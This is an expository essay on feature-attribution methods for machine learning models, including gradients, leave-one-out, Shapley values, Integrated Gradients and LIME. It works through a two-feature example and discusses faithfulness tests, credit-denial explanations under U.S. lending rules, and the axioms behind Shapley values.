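# Specifying and Checking Feature-Based Explanations of Machine Learning Models

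## What feature-based explanation methods compute

A feature-based explanation of a machine learning model identifies the parts of an input that mattered to the model's output. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, give the example of a model that predicts flu from a patient's record. The explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it, and a doctor can compare that list with medical knowledge about flu. Developers also use such lists to find models that score well by relying on irrelevant features. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it classified 94% of unseen posts correctly. The explanation of one prediction gave heavy weight to words like "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject.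 "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, nearly all of them in the atheism class.

A model here is a function f, fitted to data, that takes an input x = (x₁, …, xₙ) and returns a number, such as a price or the probability of flu. For a classifier with many labels, f is the score of the label being explained. Each of the n entries of x is a feature, one unit of the input such as a column in a table, a pixel or a word token.

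Feature-based explanations come in two forms, attributions and rationales. An attribution gives each feature a number meant to measure its importance to an output, and can be displayed as a heat map over an image or a sentence. A rationale is a selected subset of the features with no individual scores, like highlighted passages in a text. Research on language models does not always distinguish the two. For example, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) uses the term "highlight explanations" for both scored words and selected passages.

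Either form can be local or global. A local explanation concerns one output for one input, and a global explanation concerns the model's behaviour across a dataset. The difference matters because a feature can have a large influence across the dataset but none on a particular output.

A feature's importance also depends on what the input is compared with. This reference input, or distribution of inputs, is called the baseline. It might be an all-black image, a table row of average values or a sample of the training data. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) compares this to the way people assign blame to a cause by imagining it absent. Most models cannot run with an entry missing, so a method that "removes" a feature usually has to put something in its place. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) reports more than a dozen ways of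 doing this among 26 published methods, including inserting zeros or grey pixels, blurring, and drawing values from the data.

### Five methods

The gradient is the cheapest attribution to compute. The score of feature i is the derivative of the output with respect to that feature, at the input in question:

aᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ

The gradient method scores feature i by the rate at which the output changes when that feature changes very slightly and the others stay fixed. It uses no baseline. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan et al., 2013) applied the method to image classifiers and called the results saliency maps.

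Leave-one-out removal replaces the very small change with a large one. It sets one feature to its baseline value, runs the model again and records how far the output falls:

aᵢ = f(x) − f(x with feature i at its baseline value)

For images, researchers usually cover a patch and not a single pixel, as Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, did when they blocked out portions of a picture and watched the classifier's output. The model itself stays as it is. (Some statistical methods with similar names retrain the model without the feature, which is a different measurement.)

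Shapley values come from game theory, where the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of a joint venture among its members. Here the features are the members. Start from the baseline, switch the features to their actual values one at a time, and credit each with the change in output when its turn comes. The credit depends on the order, so the Shapley value is the average over all possible orders. Write v(S) for the output when the features in a set S have their actual values and the rest are at baseline. Then

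aᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out feature i. The first bracket is the probability that exactly the members of S come before i in a random order, and the second is what i adds when it joins them. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the popular method SHAP on this formula. In SHAP the starting point is the model's average output over a distribution of inputs, and v(S) is the expected output once one knows the features in S. An exact calculation needs 2ⁿ such values, so in practice SHAP software mostly estimates them, though for some kinds of model there are exact shortcuts.

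Integrated Gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, deals with a weakness of the plain gradient. Suppose a function rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At x = 2 its gradient is zero, although x is the only thing that moved the output. Integrated Gradients therefore travels in a straight line from the baseline b to the input x and accumulates the gradient along the way:

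aᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (b + t(x − b)) dt

The variable t runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. Between 20 and 300 gradient evaluations approximate the integral well enough for use.

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) needs only the ability to run the model. It makes altered copies of the input by switching off random subsets of features, which means deleting words from text or greying out patches of similar pixels in images. It runs the model on every copy, gives more weight to copies that resemble the original, and fits a simple linear model to the results. The linear model's coefficients are the attribution. The user limits how many can be nonzero to keep the attribution easy to understand.

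### One model, two sets of numbers

Take a model with two features,

f(x₁, x₂) = 3x₁ + 2x₁x₂

and explain its output at the input (1, 1) against the baseline (0, 0). The second term is an interaction: x₂ contributes nothing unless x₁ is present as well. Only four outputs come into it when each feature is either at its actual value or at baseline: f(0, 0) = 0, f(1, 0) = 3, f(0, 1) = 0 and f(1, 1) = 5.

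At the input, the derivative with respect to x₁ is 3 + 2x₂ = 5, and the derivative with respect to x₂ is 2x₁ = 2. The gradient attribution is therefore (5, 2).

For leave-one-out, setting x₁ to 0 lowers the output from 5 to f(0, 1) = 0, a drop of 5. Setting x₂ to 0 lowers it from 5 to f(1, 0) = 3, a drop of 2. The attribution is again (5, 2), and its entries sum to 7, although the output is 5.

Shapley values average each feature's credit over the two possible orders. If x₁ comes first, it raises the output from 0 to 3, and x₂ then raises it to 5, so x₁ gets 3 and x₂ gets 2. If x₂ comes first, the output stays at 0, and x₁ then raises it to 5, so x₁ gets 5 and x₂ gets 0. The averages are (3 + 5)/2 = 4 for x₁ and (2 + 0)/2 = 1 for x₂, so the attribution is (4, 1), which sums to 5.

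Integrated Gradients uses the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), which consists of the points (t, t). The derivatives along this line are 3 + 2t for x₁ and 2t for x₂, and their integrals from 0 to 1 are 4 and 1. Each integral is multiplied by the change in its feature, which is 1 for both, so the attribution is again (4, 1).

The gap between 7 and 5 is the interaction term, which equals 2 at this input and becomes zero if either feature is removed. Leave-one-out attributes the full 2 to each feature, while Shapley values and Integrated Gradients attribute half of it to each.

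The attributions (5, 2) and (4, 1) and the gradient all describe the same function correctly, but they measure different things. Setting x₂ to zero lowers the output from 5 to 3, and this drop of 2 is the value for x₂ in (5, 2). The Shapley value for x₂ is 1, which would be wrong by half as a prediction of that drop. But the Shapley attribution (4, 1) divides the output of 5 between the features with nothing left over or counted twice, which (5, 2) does not do. The gradient measures the effect of a small change, so raising x₂ by 0.01 raises the output by 0.02.

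LIME can produce either pair. With two features, there are only four possible copies of the input, including the original. If all four have equal weight and the number of features isn't capped, the best-fitting linear model has coefficients (4, 1). Ignoring the copy with both features off changes the coefficients to (5, 2). A weighting that falls off with distance from the input gives coefficients in between, so the choice of weighting determines which question the coefficients can be used to answer.

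The gradient and leave-one-out agree here because f is linear in each feature taken alone and each feature is one unit from its baseline. If 3x₁ were replaced with 3x₁², the gradient for x₁ would become 8, while leave-one-out would still give 5. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients can also differ. Sundararajan and colleagues, who introduced Integrated Gradients, give the example of min(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). Integrated Gradients attributes the whole output of 1 to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller feature all along the path from baseline to input, while Shapley values split the output equally between the two features. They call a preference between the two results "somewhat subjective".

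The choice of baseline can also change the attributions. In the worked example, moving the baseline from (0, 0) to (1, 0) changes the Integrated Gradients result to (0, 2), since x₁ no longer differs from its baseline and only the output's rise from 3 to 5 remains to be explained. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, make the same point with the function x₁x₂ and describe such cases as disagreement without error. They also cite a study of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Approximation may account for some of that disagreement, but the worked example shows that exact computation would not remove all of it.

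### Correct, tested and convincing

The numbers (5, 2) can be judged correct or incorrect only against a specification, which states what an explanation means and when it is correct. For leave-one-out, the specification could be "aᵢ is the amount by which the output would fall if feature i took its baseline value and nothing else changed." Anyone can check this by running the model. A specification for (4, 1) is harder to write because what counts as a fair share depends on the rule of division. Researchers usually state the rule as axioms, formal properties that any acceptable attribution must have.

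A criterion is a test or formal property for judging whether a method meets its specification. For example, one could delete the highest-scoring features and see whether the output drops sharply, or check that the scores sum to the right total. A method can pass a criterion without meeting the specification. In the worked example, the attribution (0, 5) sums to the required 5 but gives all the credit to a feature that produces nothing by itself.

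Many methods came without a specification. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) criticise the inventors of these methods for defining them purely as algorithms, so that each method ends up defining the problem it solves. They give the example of LIME, whose inventors never specified which features it should highlight. LIME does minimise a stated quantity, the mismatch between the linear model and the original model on inputs near x. But Haufe and colleagues have a point, because a good fit between the two models does not specify what a coefficient means to the person reading it.

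*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility, how convincing people find an explanation, from faithfulness, how accurately the explanation represents the model's behaviour. The paper's own definition of faithfulness refers to the model's reasoning process, but nobody can observe that directly, so tests examine behaviour instead. The paper describes an imaginary system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would make better decisions because they would trust the sensible-looking highlights and distrust the silly ones, yet the highlights would have no connection with how the model reached its output. Sun therefore treats utility, whether an explanation helps people reach their goal, as a third quality. When a decision has legal weight, high plausibility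 with low faithfulness is dangerous because a judge who reads a persuasive but false account of why a model predicts reoffending has no way to notice that it is false.

Predictions can be checked against right answers, but an ordinary trained model comes with no right answers for its explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot supply them, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge its explanations would not need them. A person can outline the bird in a photograph, but that only shows where the bird is, and the classifier may have learned to respond to the branch or the sky. For this reason, *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) describes the true explanation on real datasets as "fundamentally ill-defined". The model's output does not determine the scores either. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024)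 points out that there is one prediction but an unknown score for each feature, so infinitely many lists of scores add up to the same total.

Knowing the model completely does not settle which explanation is correct. The formula 3x₁ + 2x₁x₂ specifies the model in full and still supports two lists of numbers. Researchers who construct artificial data to get an answer key face the same choice. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) distinguishes the features that determine the true label in the data from the features that influence the model, whether or not it learned the right relationship. Its key describes influence on the model, measured by leave-one-out removal, which is the change in output when one component of the input is removed. For the two-feature model, such a key would be (5, 2), and correctly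 computed Shapley values would not match it.

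## Deciding what the explanation should claim

Both (5, 2) and (4, 1) correctly describe the two-feature model, so a developer has to choose between them based on what the reader intends to do with the explanation. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Position* that researchers who propose a method state what it explains and to whom. The statement need not be mathematical, but it should be precise enough for an experiment to refute it.

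What an explanation should claim depends on who will use it. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a regulator who wants to know whether sex or race unduly affects a hiring model's decisions. A physician may want to confirm that a clinical model does not depend on features with no biological relevance, and a developer may want to find every feature a model uses so they can delete the rest. A list of the features in use is enough for the developer. The regulator also needs to know how the model uses sex, because it can use sex to predict how well someone will work or give weight to sex only to cancel its effect on another feature, in which case sex is a suppressor variable.

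One way to turn a need into a specification is to write down the sentence the user will act on, then define what would make it true or false. Someone refused a loan might act on the sentence "The bank refused me because I use too much of my credit limit." This could mean that the model would have approved the same application with a lower balance, in which case the specification must include how much lower. It could mean that the balance accounts for most of the difference between this applicant and a successful one, in which case the specification must identify the successful applicant. It could also mean that people who use most of their limit tend to default, which is a claim about the world. Each reading needs its own calculation, and an answer that is correct under one reading can be wrong under another.

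### Four readings of an explanation

The simplest reading of a score is as a prediction of how much the model's output will change if the feature changes in a stated way. The leave-one-out attribution (5, 2) meets that specification for moving one feature at a time to its baseline value. This reading suits a developer tracing a wrong prediction, or an applicant who wants to know what to correct. The change has to be possible. Credit utilisation is the balance divided by the limit, so nobody can lower it while both stay fixed, and the specification should state which of them changes. The prediction covers only the model's output. Haufe and colleagues mention medical conditions that cause a symptom. Treating the symptom would change the output of a model that uses it, but would not cure the condition.

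In Shapley values such as (4, 1), each score is instead a share of the difference between two outputs. An analyst needs these shares when asked to account for the whole gap between two applicants. As the worked example showed, they are a poor guide to what happens when one feature changes.

A rationale has no scores, so it cannot predict the size of a change or divide up a difference. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, point out that people can take it to mean either that the prediction depends on the selected features or that those features are enough to support the prediction. The two readings differ when an input repeats its evidence. If two sentences of a review call a film superb, a classifier may need only one of them to label the review positive. Either sentence is then sufficient, and deleting either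 one alone does not change the label. Sufficiency is the useful reading for someone who wants to check a decision against a short passage instead of a long document. It requires a threshold as well as a baseline. In the two-feature model, keeping x₁ and setting x₂ to 0 gives an output of 3 out of 5, which is enough if the decision requires 2.5 but not if it requires 4.

Scientists and physicians often want to know which features carry information about the real-world outcome. A model's formula can't answer this, because the answer depends on the data. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, study a measure of this kind for lending. It compares the risk of default given an applicant's full record with the risk given the same record without feature j:

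Wⱼ = log-odds(default | full record) − log-odds(default | record without feature j)

The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)). Suppose that 10% of applicants default among those who match this applicant on every other feature, whatever their credit-card use, and that 20% default among those who match in card use too. The odds rise from 1/9 to 1/4, a factor of 2.25, so card use supplies ln 2.25 ≈ 0.81 units of evidence. If a record contained the same late payment in two columns, each column would supply zero evidence, because the other already contains the information. A model could still put all its weight on one column, and leave-one-out removal would then give that column a high score.

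Haufe and colleagues argue that the usual purposes of attributions, which include checking models, making scientific discoveries and choosing treatments, all require a high-scoring feature to have at least a statistical association with the outcome. Their argument is convincing for scientists and physicians, but the requirement is too strong as a general rule. A developer who wants to delete unused inputs needs to know only what the model does, and so does an applicant who only wants this particular model to approve a loan.

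### Methods before definitions

Few methods began with a choice among these readings. According to Haufe and colleagues, researchers typically design an algorithm first and then demonstrate it on datasets and models that they pick themselves, so that an apparent success may be a coincidence of what they picked. They propose a process in six steps that starts from the user:

1. Find out what information users and other stakeholders need in the particular case.
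2. Translate those needs into formal requirements and problems.
3. Design methods that solve these problems.
4. Analyse mathematically whether the methods meet the requirements.
5. Test the methods on data for which the right explanation is known.
6. Improve other qualities, such as robustness.

They give algorithmic recourse as an example of a problem that researchers have already formalised. Recourse means finding changes that would turn an unfavourable decision into a favourable one. Karimi and colleagues defined it as a search for the smallest set of interventions that produces the desired output, given a causal model of how the inputs affect one another. This definition let them show that solving the problem in general requires complete knowledge of the causal model, which observational data cannot supply. A developer who had started with an algorithm might never have noticed this requirement.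 Karimi and colleagues then developed algorithms for when the causal model is only partly known.

The second step is the hardest to check. Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can formally prove that a formal requirement matches what users meant, and they recommend seeking agreement among people from several professions. If the translation is wrong, a method can pass steps three to six without anyone noticing the error, because those steps all take the requirement as given.

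Moshkovitz and colleagues found that few explainability papers formally define explainability. They had Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Flash answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences, mostly from 2023 and 2024. The main contribution was a new method in 77% of the papers, while 11% contained a formal definition of explainability. About 56% claimed to test faithfulness, and 11% included a user study. So at least four in ten papers claimed to test faithfulness without formally defining explainability.

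These percentages are rough. The researchers answered 25 of the questions by hand and disagreed with the language model on three, or 12%. That is about one check per question, too few to show how accurate any single percentage is. An error rate of 12% is as large as the two figures of 11%, but far too small to explain the gap between 77% and 11%. The survey also covers explainability research as a whole, and only 18% of the papers were mainly about feature attribution or saliency maps. A smaller check on 2025 papers found formal definitions in none of the papers from a computer vision conference and in about 4% of those from a computational linguistics conference, though user studies were more common at both, at nearly 20%.

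Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 people who had used explanation methods after training a model. Feature attribution was the most popular kind, with 24 users naming 16 different methods. Respondents most often chose a method because it was easy to implement or well documented (52.9%), while only 29.4% cited rigorous research behind it. In addition, 44.1% said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. Most respondents (70.6%) were academics, so these problems were not simply due to research failing to reach industry. Yet 76.5% said the methods had helped them significantly or moderately. Moshkovitz and colleagues warn that satisfied users may have been more willing to respond, and that earlier research found people who were enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood.

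One argument for developing methods without first defining explanation is that definitions might emerge from practice. In deep learning, engineers found architectures and training algorithms that worked long before anyone had a theory of them, and the theory is still incomplete. Some people add that many current explanation methods are too flawed to build a theory around. Moshkovitz and colleagues don't want researchers to stop developing methods, but they reply that deep learning had a clear signal of progress in rising accuracy on shared benchmarks, which let everyone see which ideas had worked. Explainability has no such signal, so they expect more methods to add to the confusion.

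The reply is persuasive about the field in general but weaker where a task supplies the missing signal. If auditors find more planted errors with one method than with another, a company can sensibly adopt the better method and leave the theory for later. Moshkovitz and colleagues come close to this position when they recommend validating automatic metrics against people's performance on specific tasks. But somebody still has to decide that finding planted errors is the task, and that decision settles much of what a definition would settle.

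### Three choices behind a test of faithfulness

Some definitions are already implicit in existing tests. Shanklin and colleagues took eight published tests of faithfulness and rewrote each one as a set of three choices:

faithfulness of e = A[ℓ(x, x′)], with x′ drawn from ν

Here e is the explanation and x is the input it explains. The choice of comparisons, ν, determines the altered inputs x′ on which the tester runs the model. These might be copies of x without the highest-scoring features, copies with only those features, or copies with small random changes. The rule ℓ assesses the model's response to each comparison. Depending on the test, the response that favours the explanation could be a large drop in the output, no drop, or a drop of the size that the attribution predicts. Finally, A combines the assessments into one number. Most of the eight tests take an average, so large successes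 can make up for failures. One uses a correlation, which would stay the same if every score in the attribution were doubled.

Different choices of what to claim can produce opposite verdicts on the same explanations. Shanklin and colleagues construct a model with four features and an output of 20, for which each of three attributions is the most faithful by a different test. The attribution (12, 3, 2, 1) perfectly predicts single changes, because setting one feature at a time to its baseline value lowers the output by exactly those amounts. But keeping only its top two features at their actual values gives an output of 1. The attribution (2, 4, 3, 1) gets the single changes wrong, but keeping only its top two features gives an output of 7. Removing the top two features of (2, 1, 4, 3) lowers the output by 19, compared with 14 for (12, 3, 2, 1) and 15 for (2, 4, 3, 1).

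Shanklin and colleagues argue that the tests disagree because they measure different quantities. In their view, everyone accepts that a faithful explanation accurately represents the model's behaviour, but this requirement is incomplete because it doesn't specify which behaviour. They therefore reject the suggestions that researchers have rival concepts of faithfulness or that some of the tests are bad measurements of the same thing. Better measurement wouldn't resolve the disagreement, but considering how people will use the explanation can.

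Their argument depends partly on which tests they included. They considered only tests that judge an explanation by the model's outputs at the original input and at altered inputs, and they set aside tests that retrain the model, so the remaining eight naturally agree about what counts as evidence. Someone who believes that a faithful explanation must follow the model's internal computation would reject all eight, because they disagree about what "faithful" means. The framework also excludes the question of which features are informative about the real-world outcome, because running the model on altered inputs cannot answer it.

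### Giving reasons for refusing credit

Lenders in the United States face these choices because the law requires explanations. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses credit must state the "principal reasons" or tell applicants of their right to ask for them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation of the regulation requires that the reasons "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and the bureau considers a list of more than four reasons unlikely to help.

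According to passages of the interpretation cited by Shanklin and colleagues, a lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason, but it may choose its own method of selecting reasons. For example, it can pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people at or slightly above the passing score, or furthest below the average of all applicants. The bureau withdrew its guidance on complex algorithms in 2025 and changed another part of Regulation B in 2026, but Shanklin and colleagues say the duty to give accurate reasons is unaffected.

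The law therefore requires a faithful explanation but does not define what makes a reason "principal". Its purposes give some guidance. Congress expected lenders to discriminate less if they had to explain their decisions, and it wanted applicants to learn where they had fallen short so they could improve or correct mistakes in their records.

Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, proposed a procedure for finding the reasons a machine learning model declined a credit applicant. Wells Fargo, the bank where they worked, later applied for a patent on it. The procedure selects an applicant whom the model would approve as the baseline. It subtracts the baseline applicant's log-odds of default from the declined applicant's and divides the difference among the features using Shapley values. Closely related features, such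 as several counts of late payments, can be treated as a single factor, so that their values switch from one applicant's to the other's together. The factors with the largest shares of the difference become the reasons.

#### Choosing the reference applicant

The arithmetic works with any reference applicant, and Nair and colleagues leave the choice to the lender. Their illustration uses simulated data and an artificial reference with the 75th-percentile value of each feature. The model gives this reference a default risk of 1.6%, against a cut-off of 25%. One declined applicant has a risk of 29.4%. In log-odds, the applicant is at −0.88, the cut-off at −1.10 and the reference at −4.12. The applicant therefore missed approval by 0.22, but the procedure divides the full difference of 3.24 between applicant and reference among the features. More than nine-tenths of that difference lies beyond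 the cut-off, so the applicant did not need to cover it to be approved. The largest shares went to the length of the credit history (59.5%) and the number of recent credit inquiries (31.2%). These might not be the largest factors in an explanation of the 0.22 alone.

Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference close to the cut-off, for three reasons. The notice is meant to explain why the lender refused the application instead of approving it, one of the two official examples uses people at or just above the passing score, and applicants learn more from a comparison with the standard they narrowly failed to meet. Nair and colleagues discuss using the point on the cut-off nearest to the declined applicant, which would show the smallest changes needed for approval. They see two drawbacks: the cut-off's position in feature space is itself an estimate, and a reference that differs for every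 customer is hard to explain to them.

There are still many ways to choose a reference near the cut-off. Sudjianto and Burakov (Sudjianto also worked on the Wells Fargo procedure) simulated credit records and compared each declined applicant with 50 applicants who had only just passed. They chose the 50 either at random or by similarity to the declined applicant, and switching between these methods changed the leading reason for 32% of declined applicants. Replacing the fitted model with the true formula behind the simulated data changed it for only about 7%.

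The applicant below had used 53% of a $30,809 credit limit and had one account at least 90 days overdue. Sudjianto and Burakov picked this case because the shift was unusually large.

| | 50 random passing applicants | 50 most similar passing applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of credit limit used | 53% | 27% |
| Share with any late payments | 54% | 100% |
| Attribution to late payments | +1.87 | +0.61 |
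| Attribution to credit-card use | −0.07 | +1.14 |
| Total difference in log-odds | 1.76 | 1.75 |

The random group used as much of its credit as the applicant did, so late payments explain all of the difference. Everyone in the similar group also had late payments, and the applicant differs from them in using cards more heavily. Each attribution is correct for its reference group. The random group is closer to the official example, which uses averages over people near the passing score. The similar group may be more helpful to someone who wants to reapply, since a borrower can pay down a balance but can't undo a late payment.

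The information that each factor gives about default does not depend on a reference group. For this applicant it was 2.01 for late payments and 1.05 for card use, so both were bad signs. Sudjianto and Burakov warn against using these numbers as reasons for refusal, because they measure evidence about default, whereas the notice has to explain the lender's score.

#### Factors that act together

Even with a fixed reference, the lender has to decide how to treat factors that raise the risk only in combination. Shanklin and colleagues rewrite the Wells Fargo procedure in their three-part form to identify its assumptions. Each comparison replaces a group of the applicant's factors with the reference applicant's values. The assessment pairs the resulting fall in log-odds with the fraction of the notice's reasons that belong to the replaced group, and the results are combined by computing a correlation.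 With suitable weights on the groups, this ranks all notices of a given length by the average Shapley value of their reasons. The procedure therefore treats the principal reasons as the factors with the largest shares of the difference from the reference. The regulation permits this interpretation but does not require it.

Shanklin and colleagues show the consequences with an invented applicant. A short credit history and high utilisation together add 4 to the log-odds of default, but either one without the other adds nothing. Delinquency adds 3 and credit inquiries add 2.5, independently of everything else. Shapley values split the joint effect equally:

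| Factor | Shapley value | Fall in log-odds if only this factor is corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High utilisation | 2 | 4 |
| Delinquency | 3 | 3 |
| Credit inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would name delinquency and inquiries. Yet correcting either of the omitted factors would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either of the named ones. If the credit bureau had recorded the utilisation wrongly, the applicant would have no reason to check it, although no other single correction would help more. This is a serious failing because the notice is partly meant to help people find errors.

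Ranking the factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would put credit history and utilisation in the notice, but an applicant who corrected both would gain only 4, because the joint effect disappears once either factor is fixed. Correcting the two factors that Shapley values select would gain 5.5. The best pair, utilisation (or credit history) and delinquency, would gain 7, but neither ranking selects it. Ranking by individual corrections also fails when either of two bad factors is enough to trigger a penalty. When both are bad, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so each gets a score of zero and the notice might mention neither. Shapley values would give half the penalty to each.

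Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the setting justifies a reference near the cut-off but does not determine how to treat joint effects. If the notice is also meant to help applicants, a lender that uses Shapley values has to justify giving priority to the largest shares. If it instead ranks reasons by their usefulness to the applicant, its specification has to state how many corrections the lender expects the applicant to make, since the best single correction may not be part of the best pair.

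## Choosing axioms, and what they leave undetermined

An attribution whose scores are shares of a difference needs axioms to determine how to divide that difference. Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because, in every experiment they considered, they could not tell whether a bad result came from the attribution method, the model or the altered inputs. An axiom avoids this problem because one can prove that a method satisfies it for every model and input. But the proof is useful only if the axioms exclude bad methods and leave one that suits the purpose.

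### Six axioms

Below, a(f) is the attribution for model f at input x, and b is the baseline. If b is a distribution, f(b) means the model's average output over b.

Completeness requires the scores to add up to the whole difference between the output and the baseline output:

a₁ + … + aₙ = f(x) − f(b)

This rules out counting an effect twice, as leave-one-out removal does when its scores (5, 2) sum to 7 for an output of 5. It matters most when the output is an amount, such as an insurance premium, and someone wants to account for every part of it.

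Symmetry requires aᵢ = aⱼ when swapping features i and j never changes the model's output and the two features have the same value in the input and the same value in the baseline. This prevents a method from favouring a feature because of its position. Suppose a method switches features on in a fixed order and credits each with the resulting change in output. For x₁x₂x₃ at (1, 1, 1) with a baseline of zeros, it gives (0, 0, 1), although the three features play identical roles.

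Additivity over models, which many papers call linearity, requires

a(αf + βg) = α a(f) + β a(g)

for any models f and g and any numbers α and β. Many models are averages of smaller ones. A random forest, for example, averages the outputs of decision trees. The axiom excludes methods whose explanation of the forest differs from the average of their explanations of the trees.

The next axiom, called dummy, null player or sensitivity (b), requires aᵢ = 0 if changing feature i never changes the output, whatever values the other features have. Without it, a regulator who saw a positive score for sex could not conclude that a hiring model uses sex.

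The other sense of sensitivity, sensitivity (a), requires aᵢ ≠ 0 if the input and the baseline differ only in feature i and the model gives them different outputs. The plain gradient does not satisfy this requirement because it is zero wherever the function is flat. Completeness implies sensitivity (a) for any method that assigns zero to features at their baseline values, as Integrated Gradients does.

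Implementation invariance requires identical attributions for two networks that give the same output for every input, so it excludes methods whose scores depend on how a network arranges its calculations. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) gives the example of Deep SHAP, a fast approximation of Shapley values that divides credit layer by layer. If a network computes x₁x₂x₃ by first multiplying x₁ and x₂, Deep SHAP gives (1/4, 1/4, 1/2). If the network first multiplies x₂ and x₃, Deep SHAP gives (1/2, 1/4, 1/4). Shapley values computed for the whole network are 1/3 for each input variable in both cases.

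This last axiom, implementation invariance, suits specifications that concern only the relationship between inputs and outputs. A researcher who wants to know how a network calculates its output would need a different axiom, because they would want different explanations for the two versions of x₁x₂x₃, and implementation invariance rules that out.

### Useless methods that pass

A method can satisfy most of these axioms without explaining anything. Take the rule that splits the difference from the baseline equally among all n features:

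aᵢ = (f(x) − f(b)) / n

An attribution rule can satisfy several axioms without showing what any feature does. One such rule divides the difference between the model's outputs at the input and at the baseline equally among the features. The scores sum to that difference, so the rule satisfies completeness. Every feature gets the same score, so it satisfies symmetry. If a model is a weighted sum of two others, its difference from the baseline is the same weighted sum of theirs, so the rule satisfies additivity over models. It uses only outputs, so it satisfies implementation invariance. It also satisfies sensitivity, since every score is nonzero whenever the two outputs differ. Calculating the scores requires only the two outputs and the number of features.

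Only the axiom about unused features excludes the equal split. If we add a third feature x₃ that the model 3x₁ + 2x₁x₂ ignores, the equal split still gives x₃ a third of the output at the input (1, 1, 1) with a baseline of zeros.

Each of the other three axioms in Shapley's original set also excludes something that the remaining five would allow. The table applies five methods to the same model and input.

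| Method | Attribution | Axiom it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Split equally among all features | (1.67, 1.67, 1.67) | Zero for unused features |
| Split equally among the features the model uses | (2.5, 2.5, 0) | Additivity over models |
| Switch features on in the fixed order x₁, x₂, x₃ | (3, 2, 0) | Symmetry |
| Leave-one-out removal | (5, 2, 0) | Completeness |
| Shapley values | (4, 1, 0) | None |

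The second method fails additivity. It gives (3, 0, 0) for the model 3x₁ and (1, 1, 0) for 2x₁x₂, which add up to (4, 1, 0), but it gives (2.5, 2.5, 0) for the sum of the two models.

Leave-one-out removal is useful even though it fails the completeness axiom. It gives the right answer to someone who wants to know the effect of removing one feature, so requiring completeness would exclude that answer.

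### How four axioms lead to Shapley values

Shapley values start from a value function v, which gives an output v(S) for every set S of "present" features. Shapley proved in 1953 that once v is fixed, only one attribution satisfies completeness, symmetry, additivity and zero for unused features, with all four now applied to v.

The two-feature model 3x₁ + 2x₁x₂ illustrates the proof, which Sarpong and Commey outline. One part of its value function contributes 3 whenever x₁ is present, and the other contributes 2 whenever both features are present. In the first part x₂ does nothing, so it gets zero, and completeness gives the whole 3 to x₁. In the second part the features are interchangeable, so symmetry and completeness give them 1 each. By additivity, x₁ gets 4 in total and x₂ gets 1. Any value function with v(∅) = 0 breaks up in exactly one way into parts like these, each contributing a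 fixed amount when a particular group of features is present, so the four axioms determine the attributions for all such functions.

In 1985 Young proved a second version of the theorem, which replaces additivity and zero for unused features with a monotonicity axiom: if a feature adds at least as much to every set in one game as in another, its score in the first game must be at least as high. Lundberg and Lee relied on this version when they introduced SHAP, but claimed that symmetry followed from the other axioms. Sundararajan and Najmi disproved this with the fixed-order method, which satisfies the other axioms but isn't symmetric. van Batenburg (2025), in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, gives a full proof with the symmetry axiom restored. The 2026 survey by Sarpong and Commey still states the theorem without it. The error does not affect SHAP scores, since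 Shapley values are symmetric.

These theorems apply to exact formulas, which software often only approximates. In *Do Explanations Explain?*, Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues therefore test axioms by experiment. They start with an image of random noise and add a patch that makes the network favour one label. They then optimise a second patch so that it raises the score of another label but leaves the first label's score almost unchanged, whether or not the first patch is there. An explanation of the first label should give the second patch almost no credit, so they measure the share of the total credit it receives.

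### What remains open after the axioms

The uniqueness theorem applies only once someone has chosen a value function v, because a model does not come with one. Sundararajan and Najmi compare several. In the baseline version, v(S) is the model's output when the features in S have their actual values and the others have the values of one reference input. The random-baseline version, often called marginal, averages this output over many reference inputs. In the conditional version, v(S) is the model's average output over the cases in the data that match the input on the features in S. Each version gives Shapley values that satisfy the four axioms with respect to its own v, but the scores can be very different.

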